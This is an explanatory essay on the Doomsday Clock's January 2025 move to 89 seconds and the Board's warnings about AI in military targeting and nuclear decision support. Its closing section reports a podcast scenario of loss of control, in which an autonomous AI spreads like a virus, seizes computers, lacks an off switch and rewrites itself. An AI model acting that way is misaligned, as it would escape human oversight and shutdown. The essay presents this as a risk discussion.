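# The January 2025 Doomsday Clock decision and its warning about military AI

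## What the Doomsday Clock is and how AI came into it

The Doomsday Clock is a symbol of how close humanity is to destroying itself with its own technology. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit publisher in Chicago, has kept it since 1947 and announces its time every January in minutes or seconds to midnight. On 28 January 2025 the Bulletin moved the Clock from 90 seconds to 89, the closest it had ever been. It cited nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies. Artificial intelligence appeared mainly under disruptive technologies, because armies had begun to use it to choose targets and might one day use it to support decisions about nuclear weapons.

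The Bulletin grew out of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Some of the project's scientists had tried to prevent the bomb's use on people. In June 1945 a group that included Leo Szilard and the Nobel laureate James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited area first, and nearly 70 project staff signed a later petition, as the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained* recounts. Both efforts failed, and within weeks of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki the scientists had founded the Bulletin to tell the public what they had made and what it meant. The Bulletin's account of its founders has since changed. Its Clock statements of 2017 to 2019 credited only University of Chicago scientists, while the list of founders in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025), the statement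 behind the 89-second setting, begins with Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer.

The first issues were mimeographed collections of articles. In 1947 the editors turned the newsletter into a magazine and needed a cover. Martyl Langsdorf, a painter married to a Manhattan Project physicist, drew a clock counting down to nuclear war. She set it at seven minutes to midnight, which became the baseline for every later setting. She chose that time because "it looked good to my eye", according to Michigan Public's *The Doomsday Clock has never been closer to metaphorical midnight* (2025).

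Midnight originally meant a nuclear exchange. The Bulletin has since widened it to any man-made catastrophe that ends civilization, even if humanity survives. Daniel Holz, the University of Chicago astrophysicist who chairs the body that sets the time, told the podcaster Liron Shapira (2026) that people might survive midnight in a world without electricity, phones or functioning governments. The image suits nuclear war, which could be over within an hour, better than it suits climate change. Rachel Bronson, a former chief executive of the Bulletin, has conceded that it is hard to tell before midnight from after it with climate change. But she defends the metaphor, in remarks quoted by the University of Chicago, because the climate has tipping points with no way back, even if the effects take years to arrive.

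### How the Board sets the time

The Bulletin's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided where the hands should stand until his death in 1973. He talked to scientists and policy experts around the world and explained his reasoning in the magazine. Today the Bulletin's Science and Security Board (the Board) decides. Its 18 members are experts in fields from diplomacy and military history to nuclear science. They meet twice a year and consult the Board of Sponsors, which included nine Nobel laureates in 2025.

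Holz described the procedure to Shapira. The Board splits into groups by subject, and each group writes white papers on the dangers in its field. Everyone then meets, and the groups present what happened over the past year and what they are watching. Holz said the biologists reliably give the most frightening presentation. Their recent worry is mirror life, synthetic organisms with the opposite molecular handedness to everything in nature, which might spread without limit because nothing has evolved to eat them. After the presentations, the Board asks whether the past year made things better or worse, and it sets the time by "informed discussion and consensus" rather than by calculation. Holz would like a calculation, and has been working on a "doomsday equation" with a term for each danger. He finds that even mild interactions between the dangers change the answer radically.

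The people who set the Clock do not always reach consensus easily. In 1991, when the Clock made its largest move, the Bulletin admitted that its directors had started out with different views. In introducing the 2019 statement, Bronson thanked the editor John Mecklin for blending the Board's differences into one text and called this no easy feat.

The process produces only a single time and a written statement. The Board does not publish how much weight it gives each reason, so outsiders, and perhaps the Board itself, cannot work out how much of a given move is due to AI and how much to missiles or bird flu.

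The time is also not a forecast. "The Doomsday Clock is not predictive," Holz told Shapira, and the Bulletin compares itself to a doctor who weighs symptoms and says what could happen if the patient does nothing. When the Clock first moved, in 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, the editors told Americans not to expect bombs within a month or a year but to be deeply alarmed. Eighty-nine seconds does not convert into a date or a probability. When Shapira pressed him for a probability, Holz gave a personal estimate, separate from the Clock, that the chance of civilization ending from any cause over roughly a century was most likely 30 or 40 percent, perhaps as high as 50.

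### The settings from 1947 to 2023

John Simpson, one of the Bulletin's founders, recalled that the Clock's designers gave it a range of 15 minutes because nobody thought they would need more in their lifetimes. For four decades the hands stayed inside that range and moved almost entirely in response to the nuclear arms race.

The hands reached two minutes to midnight in 1953, after the United States and then the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear weapons within a year of each other. Rabinowitch wrote that the time was near when each major power could destroy the cities of any other at will. The Board quoted him in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018), when it returned the hands to that position. Its reasons were North Korea's weapons, inaction on climate change and what it saw as a breakdown of international order.

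The clock was set furthest from midnight in December 1991, when it moved from 10 minutes to 17, beyond the end of its original scale. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new era* (2023), a reprint of that month's editorial, explains the change. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty cutting their long-range nuclear arsenals, a coup by hardliners in Moscow had failed, and President Bush had announced that he would withdraw thousands of tactical nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev responded within days by taking similar steps and suspending nuclear testing.

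Most of the later moves were toward midnight, and they grew smaller. In 2017 the Board moved the hands by less than a full minute for the first time. In January 2020 it moved them from two minutes to 100 seconds before midnight. The Bulletin would now count in seconds, "not hours, or even minutes", Bronson said in *'Doomsday Clock' closer to midnight than ever* (2020). The reasons that year were nuclear war and climate change, with online information warfare as a "threat multiplier", something that makes other dangers more likely or harder to deal with. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2020) blamed national leaders for ending or undermining several major arms control treaties.

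The Bulletin moved the clock to 90 seconds to midnight in January 2023. *2023 'Doomsday Clock'* (Grant and Hutchinson, 2023) reported that the Bulletin attributed the move to the war that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to Moscow's thinly veiled nuclear threats.

### AI in the statements before 2025

Climate change entered the Board's deliberations in 2007. By 2016, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' standing description of the Clock, printed in *It is still three minutes to midnight*, also included "new technologies emerging in other domains". Bronson's preface to *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017) named AI, alongside biology and the cyber realm, as a field whose innovations might come to pose challenges on the scale of nuclear weapons and climate change. The Board wrote about "autonomous machine systems", giving self-driving cars as the benign example. It warned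 that without good governance, such systems could become an existential threat in the coming decades, meaning a threat to humanity as a whole or to modern civilization. It singled out lethal autonomous weapons, which identify and destroy targets without human intervention. Quartz reported at the time that the group also worried about intelligent machines gaining control of nuclear weapons, though it considered this less immediate than climate change or the nuclear arsenals themselves.

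The wording grew stronger over the next two years. In 2018 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listed autonomous weapons, along with the hacking of internet-connected devices and the misuse of gene editing, among things that "already pose potential global security risks". *A new abnormal*, its 2019 statement, devoted a paragraph to AI. The Board wrote that machine intelligence was advancing at a "largely unmanaged pace", and it was again particularly concerned about weapons that make kill decisions without human supervision. It called for an international system of cooperation on AI but did not say what the system should contain. But the statement has pages on arms control and carbon emissions, and it discusses information warfare at several times the length it gives AI.

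AI became more prominent in the Board's statements after ChatGPT's release. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (January 2024), the Board called the advance of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other material on request) the previous year's most significant development in disruptive technology. It noted that some respected experts now feared for humanity's survival, while others thought such fears were speculative and a distraction from the harm AI was already doing. The Board did not take a side on how likely the worst case was, but it said that AI can do physical harm only through a link to devices that change the physical world. As an example, it wrote that connecting a nuclear launch button to ChatGPT would certainly create an existential threat, but that the threat would come from the nuclear weapons and the people who had made the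 connection.

One can object that the principle is less conclusive than it seems, because people are already making such connections. The Board itself described an autonomous laboratory, run by robots, that used the output of language models to make new materials. It also reported that military use of AI was already extensive in intelligence, surveillance, simulation and training, and that the United States planned to deploy thousands of autonomous, non-nuclear weapon systems within two years. But it also noted some early moves toward regulation, including a draft European law, an executive order from President Biden, and a declaration on responsible military use of AI endorsed by 51 states.

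For all the new attention to AI, the Clock stayed at 90 seconds that January.

The following month Bronson, then still chief executive, stated the Bulletin's position more bluntly. She said that talk of an "Oppenheimer moment" for AI had sounded familiar to her organisation and that it had listened, but "we're not yet convinced that it's existential", or that AI was anything other than a tool still under human control. Two years later Shapira put this remark to Holz and complained that it treated a question of probability as a yes-or-no question. Holz agreed that the criticism was fair. He said the Board had debated whether "AI risk" should mean a multiplier of many other dangers or the specific scenario in which a superintelligent system escapes control. History gives some basis for estimating the odds of nuclear war, but for AI he saw only a "cloud of uncertainty". He added that the field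 had moved quickly and that his own estimate would have been different five years earlier.

The Board's views on AI were fairly settled by the time of its 2025 decision. It had worried about autonomous weapons since at least 2017, it regarded AI mostly as something that makes other dangers worse, and it was reluctant to rank loss of control over AI alongside nuclear war.

### The announcement of 28 January 2025

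The Bulletin announced the new time at the United States Institute of Peace in Washington. Four members of the Board presented it: Holz, cyber policy scholar Herb Lin, public health specialist Suzet McKinney, and physicist Robert Socolow, who spoke about the climate. They appeared with Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia and Nobel peace laureate who chairs The Elders, a group of retired world leaders. "Every second counts," Santos said, according to the Bulletin's press release, *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight* (Dombovari, 2025).

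The one-second move was the smallest in the Clock's history, compared with 420 seconds in 1991 and ten in 2023. The Board wrote in its 2025 statement that, with the world already so near the precipice, even a single second should count as a sign of extreme danger.

The Board wrote that the war in Ukraine could turn nuclear at any moment through a rash decision, an accident or a miscalculation. It added that arms control was collapsing and that countries without nuclear weapons were beginning to consider building them. On climate, it noted that the average air temperature in the first nine months of 2024 was 1.54 degrees Celsius above the pre-industrial level, that emissions were still rising, and that most governments were failing to fund the changes needed. On biology, it cited the spread of bird flu to farm animals and some people, the construction of high-containment laboratories at a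 pace that oversight was not matching, and the risk that AI would help terrorists or states design biological weapons that have no countermeasure.

AI thus turned up outside its own heading, and it did so again where the Board discussed misinformation, its threat multiplier for that year.

The Board wrote that 2024 had brought no calamitous new nuclear developments, and Holz said that all the factors, including AI, "were not new in 2024". The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Atomic scientists adjust ‘Doomsday Clock’ closer than ever to midnight* (2025) reported his complaint that leaders had made too little progress on any of them. The remaining group of factors, disruptive technologies, included drones, hypersonic missiles and the military rivalry in space as well as AI. Lin discussed this group in the press release, starting with how far machines should make or support military decisions.

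## The Board's argument about military AI

The Board made its main case about AI in a section of the 2025 statement headed "Disruptive technologies to watch in 2025". It began with large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and the public argument over whether they could end humanity. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called the idea that they could do so on their own "highly speculative", but added that the dangers, "existential or otherwise", would grow as developers released new generations of models. It named only one model, GPT-4, which was then almost two years old.

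The Board then repeated its principle from the year before, that AI can do physical harm only through a device, but added that it can also do harm through the decisions people make about the physical world. This includes software with no connection to any weapon, since a program that only prints a list of names can get people killed if officers act on the list.

The wider version of the principle also proves less, because nearly everything a dangerous AI system might do would involve a device or a human decision somewhere, whether it talked an employee into handing over a password or sent a gene sequence to a laboratory. So the principle cannot show that the speculative danger is small, and some critics would complain that the Board had passed over loss of control. It is more useful for deciding where to look first, which is wherever software is already closely connected to something lethal.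 For the Board this meant weapons, and "most especially" the possible future use of AI in nuclear weapons. Even an AI system that was not very capable could contribute to a catastrophe there if it was wrong at a moment when people believed it.

### What armies were doing with AI by January 2025

The Board supported this argument with claims about what armed forces were doing or planning. Most had a sound basis, but some were much better supported than others. Readers had little help telling which, because the technology section in the PDF of the statement has no links to sources, while the sections on nuclear weapons, climate and biology have dozens.

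The Board cited "multiple reports" over the previous year of AI in weapons targeting in Ukraine, and this claim was well supported. Ukrainian companies were openly developing software that keeps a small attack drone locked on its target after Russian jamming cuts the pilot's signal. Alex Karp, chief executive of the American data company Palantir, said in 2023 that its software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, though he was talking about his own product. The Board did not distinguish between these uses. The drone software takes over the last stretch of the flight after a pilot has picked the target, whereas software that searches satellite images and drone video for enemy vehicles helps to decide what to attack.

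The Board was more guarded about Gaza, writing that Israel had "reportedly" used an AI-based system to create target lists. The best-known account came in April 2024 from the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which had interviewed six intelligence officers. According to the officers, a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and staff often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. But it had publicised another system, the Gospel, as a way to produce targets quickly. Israel's use of AI to help generate targets was therefore not really in dispute, but the officers' anonymous testimony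 conflicted with the military's denial over whether the software picked out individual people and how carefully officers checked it.

The Board also wrote that the US military was asking contractors to build AI into its non-nuclear command and control systems. Public contracts support this. In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to identify possible targets in imagery and shows them to commanders. Language models were at an earlier stage. That February, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Scale AI would build tests to help the Pentagon identify models ready for military use.

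The Board correctly said that the United States planned to deploy thousands of autonomous weapon systems, but its timing, "in the next two years," was out of date. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, had announced the plan, called Replicator, in August 2023 with a deadline of 18 to 24 months. The Board had described it in much the same terms in January 2024, and by January 2025 the deadline was only seven months away. Some of the machines were reconnaissance drones rather than weapons, and Pentagon policy still required human judgment over the use of force. Replicator was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed for the Board's main worry in conventional war, lethal autonomous weapons.

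The Board's weakest claim was that, "according to public statements", Russia was planning to incorporate AI in its nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The Board did not say who had made the statements. *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* has similar wording, but its phrase about public statements is in a sentence on information and cyber operations. The next sentence says only that Russia is "likely" to apply AI in commanding its nuclear forces.

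Other research suggests the same. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, a report for the European Leadership Network think tank, compared how the five recognised nuclear powers viewed the use of AI in this field. She found official sources on at least some of the functions she examined for every country except Russia, for which she found only the writings of experts. Some of these experts discussed using AI to plan retaliation and to transmit launch orders semi-automatically, but they generally agreed that humans should keep the central role in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), one of the surveys she used for her comparison, drew its material on nuclear command mainly from Russian military journals. Officers' debates in a journal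 show interest in an idea but do not establish that the government plans to adopt it. Russia is secretive enough that a plan could exist without public trace, but the Board said that the statements were public.

The Board was, if anything, too cautious in what it said about the United States. It wrote that the head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, had recently found it "conceivable" that AI would become part of decision-support systems for nuclear weapons. These systems gather, filter or recommend information for a person who makes the final decision. The commander, General Anthony Cotton, had sounded more definite in October 2024, when he said in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* (Cotton, 2024) that "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" were already in development to help leaders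 respond to complex and urgent situations. He also said that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us".

Cotton did not explain what the tools would do, and official secrecy makes it hard to find out. Saltini traces the use of AI in nuclear systems to the Cold War, when both superpowers automated parts of early warning and missile targeting with programs that followed fixed rules. American early-warning sensors now use simpler forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. Deep learning would be a bigger change, because engineers cannot readily trace how such a system reached its answer. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, listed factors that might slow its adoption, including unreliable output, vulnerability to cyberattack and a shortage of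 good data.

### A nuclear decision that a human still makes

In the press release, Lin assumed that generals like Cotton would keep their word. He asked how and when, "if at all", AI should support the final decision on nuclear weapons, even if a human always makes it. Dombovari printed the question without an answer. It is a better question than whether a machine will launch the weapons, because many steps come before the final decision. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists five functions in the American system, and a promise to keep humans in charge of the decision covers one of them. The five are managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision and directing the forces.

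Suppose that during a crisis a satellite detects bursts of heat over an adversary's territory. An AI system compares them with what it has learned about missile launches, adds recent intelligence on troop movements, and reports an attack with high confidence. A second program drafts options for a response. Cotton described the appeal of this step at a think-tank event in November 2024, recorded in CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), saying that if a president asked for a plan, he would rather promise options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. The president then reads a short briefing and chooses. A human makes the decision, but software has already assessed whether there is an attack and shaped the list of responses.

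The first risk is a false alarm. Nobody has data from a real nuclear exchange, so developers would have to train the system partly on invented scenarios, and it might mistake a natural event for a launch. Natural events have caused false alarms before. In 1960 radar mistook the moon rising over Norway for a Soviet missile attack, and in 1967 a solar flare disrupted American radars in a way that analysts first blamed on Soviet jamming. 404 Media's *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* recounts several such cases in which people worked out that the machines had failed. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told the outlet that operators knew their systems were fallible and learned from each diagnosed fault how to interpret later readings. He thought this might still be possible with AI, since people can learn to recognize its typical mistakes without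 fully understanding their cause. But it would take rigorous testing, and decision-makers would have to know those mistakes well.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on what the president knows about the system. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any one day is one in 100,000, and the system detects 99 percent of real attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. Over 100,000 days it would produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, one true one. An alarm would therefore have only about a 1 percent chance of being real, even if the display showed high confidence. If a second system with its own sensors and the same error rates also reported an attack, the chance would rise to about 91 percent. But if the second system used the same data and always made the same mistakes, the chance would still be 1 percent. The two situations could look identical on the president's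 screen. A crisis raises the starting odds of an attack, but it does not make a shared error easier to spot.

Saltini's project tested situations of this kind in two tabletop exercises with experts from the five nuclear powers. Many participants preferred traditional systems to AI for both data analysis and early warning. Leaders in the exercises tended to trust the AI's advice when it matched what they already believed, so a recommendation to escalate would most influence those already inclined to escalate. Younger participants were more willing to accept the system's output, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Participants also stressed the need for separate warning systems that do not all rely on the same AI data sources, the precaution the arithmetic above suggests. Because these were role-playing exercises, they show how such mistakes could happen but do not measure how often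 they would.

There is still a serious case for using AI here. Tired officers make mistakes too, and a system that combined data from many sensors might recognise a false alarm sooner than they would. One reason for automating early warning in the Cold War was to give officials more time to think before retaliating. Cotton made a similar argument when he said that AI could give leaders more "decision space", in the words of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024). Whether it would depends on how they use the time saved. If planning takes two minutes instead of two hours, a president can spend the difference checking the warning, or officials can come to expect an answer in two minutes. The quicker answer is more tempting when an adversary has equally fast tools. Cotton also called for research into the unexpected behaviour of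 AI models and their "indirect integration" into nuclear decisions, which is close to what Lin was asking.

### Biological weapons and disinformation

The Board gave less space to AI in biology. It wrote that people now widely recognised the danger of combining the two, but that governments and scientists were reluctant to restrict AI in biological research because they might miss important breakthroughs. The Board did not resolve that conflict either. It recommended five steps against biological threats, including better disease surveillance and fewer high-containment laboratories, but did not mention AI in any of them.

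Disinformation, which the Board called a threat multiplier, affects the human decisions described in the Board's principle. The Board argued that AI makes falsehoods easier to spread and harder to detect, and that a public that cannot agree on facts will respond badly to nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Its evidence was weaker than its language suggested. It cited numerous reports that Chinese and Russian campaigns had tried to subvert the 2024 American elections, but it did not say how much AI had contributed or whether the campaigns had changed any votes. It said only that deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, "could have" consequential effects in the future.

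### What the Board counted as progress

The Board was encouraged that many countries were recognising the importance of regulating AI, citing the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. It proposed no rules itself, but wrote that governments would first have to agree on the particular fields, such as the military or biotechnology, in which common rules might govern AI, and then on what the rules should be and how to carry them out.

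Neither example did much about the Board's main worry. The AI Act exempts systems that states use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Biden's order dealt mostly with civilian AI, and President Trump had revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and eight days before the Bulletin moved the Clock. The Board still listed the order as a current step, but it had probably finished the statement before the inauguration, since it called the Biden administration "outgoing" elsewhere in the text. The Board had also dropped the one military example from its 2024 list, the declaration on responsible military use of AI.

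The statement omits a more relevant development, China's agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In August 2024 Cotton had told reporters that American strategic forces did not allow AI to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, but that Russia and China might, The Washington Times (2024) reported. On 16 November Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Peru and affirmed that people must stay in charge of any choice to use nuclear arms. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss* (2024) quoted the White House's account of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had submitted a similar joint document in 2022, according to War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, so the new element was China's agreement. The Board did cover Chinese diplomacy elsewhere in the statement, quoting two Chinese proposals for a treaty against using nuclear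 weapons first and noting that the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council had not responded.

The understanding was only a sentence long and included no way to check that either side kept to it. Russia was not a party, and SIPRI (2025) found that in June 2025 still only just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they would keep human control over nuclear use. The sentence also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Lin had been willing to assume would stay with a human. An American framework of October 2024, which the Board also did not mention, came closer to his question by barring government agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

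## How the decision was received

Most news reports of the 2025 decision mentioned AI, usually near the end of a list and without explaining how armies were using it. Reuters gave it the most prominence. The first sentence of its story, which the Hawaii Tribune-Herald carried, listed "military applications of artificial intelligence" after Russian nuclear threats and tensions in other hot spots, but before climate change. The Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight amid threats of climate change* (2025) put AI last in both its headline and its list of threats. AI on the battlefield also came last in Semafor's *'Doomsday Clock' scientists say humanity is closer to peril than ever before* (2025). In ABC News' *2025 'Doomsday Clock'*, Hutchinson (2025) mentioned AI only as an example of a disruptive technology and said nothing about weapons.

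The Bulletin's press release probably shaped some of this coverage. The subheading above Dombovari's text listed nuclear weapons, the climate crisis, AI, infectious diseases and the conflicts in Ukraine and the Middle East. NPR's story on the Michigan Public website gave the same five in the same order, as did *Clock close to midnight*, an account by the British think tank BASIC of a later conference in the House of Lords. The list included AI as one of the reasons for the decision but left out the argument behind it. The Associated Press, ABC and NPR omitted Lin's question about nuclear decisions. Common Dreams (2025), a progressive American news site, said that AI "features prominently" in the statement's technology section, but the passage it quoted was about disinformation.

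### Supporters and governments

The fullest endorsement of the warning about military AI came from Juan Manuel Santos, who had helped to unveil the Clock and so was not an independent judge. In his speech, which The Elders' *Every second counts* gives in full, he said that AI was "racing ahead of our ability to govern it", and that its use in military systems threatened to bring automated warfare to a world in which rival states hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. He asked governments to keep to the Paris climate agreement, support the World Health Organization, negotiate cuts in nuclear stockpiles and sign the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but he did not propose any rule for military AI.

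Disarmament groups followed a similar pattern. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *89 Seconds to Midnight* (2025) gave one sentence to military AI in Ukraine and the Middle East. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) summarised the concern at more length, but it credited the Board with the point about 12,000 warheads, which is in Santos's speech, not the Board's technology section. CND's general secretary, Sophie Bolt, then spoke only about nuclear war. She criticised Britain's military role in Ukraine and its silence over reports that American nuclear weapons might be back on British soil.

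Some of this support was organised in advance. According to Physicians for Social Responsibility, the Bulletin worked with the group Rethink Media to connect campaigners with the announcement, and Rethink Media ran three workshops to teach local leaders about nuclear issues, interviews and opinion articles. This was not improper, but it makes the endorsements better evidence that the Clock is useful to campaigners than that its reasoning about AI is sound.

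The Board had addressed its appeal to the United States, China and Russia. A search found a response from only one national government, Russia's. The day after the announcement, a reporter asked the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, whether the new setting was part of a Western effort to raise tensions. Peskov did not say that it was. He called it the view of "some scientists and organizations" and said there was "every reason to be concerned", according to TASS's *Adjustment of Doomsday Clock highlights global tensions, says Kremlin spokesman* (2025). He did not mention AI or the Board's claim that Russia planned to use it in nuclear command and control.

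The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, came closer to the Board's argument in February 2025, when he told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the weaponization of AI was moving "at an alarming pace". UN Geneva's *Nuclear weapons are ‘one-way road to annihilation’ warns Guterres* (2025) mentions the Clock in its report on the speech but does not quote Guterres on it.

### Was one second too little?

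Some of the harshest criticism came from people who agreed with the Board about the dangers. Medea Benjamin, a co-founder of the American peace group CodePink, and Nicolas Davies, a journalist who does research for the group, went through the statement's warnings one by one in *Doomsday Clock Needs Adjusting* (2025). They quoted what it said about AI-designed biological weapons, AI in military targeting and machines' part in nuclear decisions, and could not see how these warnings led to moving the clock by only one second.

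Their best argument was a comparison with the ten-second move of January 2023. Since then, they wrote, Western countries had sent Ukraine tanks, F-16s and long-range missiles and let it use them inside Russia, war had begun in Gaza, and the nuclear powers had kept enlarging their arsenals. If the invasion of Ukraine justified ten seconds, these two years had to justify more than one. They suspected the Board of hedging so that it would not seem alarmist if the world survived. They objected that such a tiny move would lead the public to think there was little new to worry about.

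The Board had tried to answer this complaint in advance by insisting that even one second mattered. Holz told the Associated Press that at the edge of a precipice "the one thing you don't want to do" is move forward. This explains why a small move can be serious, but not why this one was so much smaller than the last. The short time left on the clock doesn't explain it either, since the moves of 2020 and 2023 used up about 17 and 10 percent of the time then remaining, compared with 1.1 percent in 2025. A move in proportion to the one in 2023 would have been nine seconds.

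A better defence is that the Board judges only the past year, and it had found no calamitous new nuclear developments in 2024. Benjamin and Davies counted events since January 2023. Some of these, including the start of the war in Gaza, happened in 2023, which the Board had already considered when it left the Clock at 90 seconds in January 2024. Their criticism is therefore partly of that earlier decision.

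But a yearly test could miss a large change that happens gradually. Armies adopted AI over time, with no single event comparable to an invasion. Each year might look only slightly worse than the one before, so the board might never move the hands in response.

CodePink has an alternative, a "Peace Clock" that counts steps toward nuclear disarmament. It begins with a ban on weapons in space and the revival of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and ends with the abolition of all nuclear weapons. None of the steps that Benjamin and Davies describe concerns AI. Danaka Katovich, CodePink's national co-director, made nearly the opposite objection to the Clock, writing in a piece quoted by Common Dreams that "doom isn't good enough to get us to where we need to go".

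### What a second is worth

Other critics thought that no number of seconds would have meant much. Splinter's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running Out of Room*, written in the week of the announcement, asked what one second represents on a symbolic clock and answered, "Who can say." It doubted that anyone would act differently at 89 seconds than at 90. The Board could go on moving the hands a second each year as a reprimand, but at some point people would stop listening, and perhaps they already had. (At that rate the Clock would reach midnight in 2114.)

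Mediaite's *Stop Taking the ‘Doomsday Clock’ Seriously*, an opinion piece about the earlier move to 90 seconds, was ruder. It said the setting was based on "vibes" rather than any equation or data. It had a good example in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, probably the most dangerous standoff in history, when the Clock read seven minutes to midnight. A year later the Bulletin moved it back to twelve, although the Cold War was far from over.

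The Clock's move away from midnight in 1963 is easier to defend than its failure to move during the Cuban missile crisis the year before. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, which was a real improvement. The crisis was over within weeks, and the Clock is meant to reflect trends, so one can say that it was never designed to catch such an event. But then it cannot show how close the world is to disaster on any particular day, even though the picture of a clock suggests that it does.

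The arithmetic also supports the sceptics. The Bulletin has no rule for turning seconds into probability, so moving the Clock by one second, about 1.1 percent of the 90 that remained, does not necessarily mean a 1.1 percent rise in danger. If danger rises in a straight line from zero at 15 minutes, the Clock's original range, to certainty at midnight, the move added about 0.1 of a percentage point and brought the chance of catastrophe to 90 percent, far higher than Holz believes. If danger is instead inversely proportional to the time left, and 85 seconds, the setting of January 2026, means a 40 percent chance over a century, the move from 90 to 89 added about 0.4 of a point. Both changes are much smaller than the uncertainty in Holz's own estimate, which is tens of points.

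Some of Holz's other remarks to Shapira make the difficulty worse. He said that early 2026 was the most dangerous moment in the Clock's history. He also said that humanity had probably had a less than even chance of getting through the Cold War, and he put the chance of civilization ending over roughly the next century at most likely 30 or 40 percent. On those figures the Cold War was more dangerous than the whole century ahead, yet the Clock never came closer than two minutes to midnight during it. These were guesses made in conversation, and Holz stressed how uncertain they were, but they suggest that even the chair of the Board does not think fewer seconds always mean a higher probability.

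Holz did not really defend the number as a measurement. "We get one number," he told Shapira, with no room for the range of possibilities behind it. Shapira suggested that the Board first estimate a probability and then publish a table for converting it into clock time. Holz loved the idea and said he was attempting this with his "doomsday equation". This would address Mediaite's complaint about the missing equation but not its complaint about missing data. Civilization has not ended before, so the probability cannot be calculated from past cases, and the result would depend heavily on experts' estimates. But outsiders could see those estimates and tell whether the Board had raised its figure for AI from one year to the next, which they cannot do now.

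The Clock's defenders can also say that it is supposed to get attention. *No second to spare*, which Board member Manpreet Sethi wrote for the United Nations University, describes the Clock as designed to "exhort" leaders to take existential dangers seriously (Sethi 2025). It has had some success by this standard, since Physicians for Social Responsibility counted nearly 12,000 media stories in the days after the 2023 move. But Benjamin and Davies thought the 2025 announcement made little impact in a news cycle full of Donald Trump. The thin coverage of military AI also showed that attention to the Clock does not always extend to the reasons behind its setting.

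### The missing danger

Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, a podcast about whether AI will destroy humanity, interviewed Holz in early 2026. The Board had moved the Clock to 85 seconds a few weeks before, so they were discussing the 2026 statement, not the 2025 one. Shapira granted that the Board had warned about the misuse of AI, but objected that it had left out loss of control, the danger that a capable system pursues aims its makers did not intend and cannot be stopped. "I don't think that you guys have ever explicitly acknowledged AI misalignment risk," he told Holz.

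Holz asked Shapira for a full scenario. Shapira described a company, or even a lone researcher, building a system that can run for a long time without human input. The system works out how to spread like a virus and seizes computers, and its makers discover they forgot to build an off switch. He compared it to the Morris worm, a 1980s program that spread across much of the early internet because of a bug its author could no longer fix. An AI system might also rewrite itself, and Shapira said nobody knew how to make sure its successors kept the aims people had given it. Holz agreed that all of this was a concern, especially in an arms race where companies and countries treat any talk of safety as a way to lose. He was "more fuzzy" about what would happen once nobody could turn the system off.

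Shapira put the chance of losing control to a superintelligent AI by 2050 at about 50 percent. Holz said that he would probably end up around 10 or 20 percent, with large uncertainty, and that he was open to a much higher figure. It is not entirely clear what he was estimating, because Shapira asked about control but later in the interview restated the answer as a chance of human extinction, and Holz did not object. The estimate was Holz's personal view, not a finding of the Board.

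Anyone who rates the danger that high might be expected to say so in writing. Holz replied that the Board did discuss misalignment, and that it was "definitely one of the reasons" AI appeared in the statement as a growing concern. He said the alignment problem and the question of a kill switch underlay the statement's call for regulation and guardrails, but added, "At least that's what I have in mind when I read this document." When Shapira said that an ordinary reader would never guess it, Holz said that this would be unfortunate and that he would reread the text. He expected the Board to be more specific about AI in future years.

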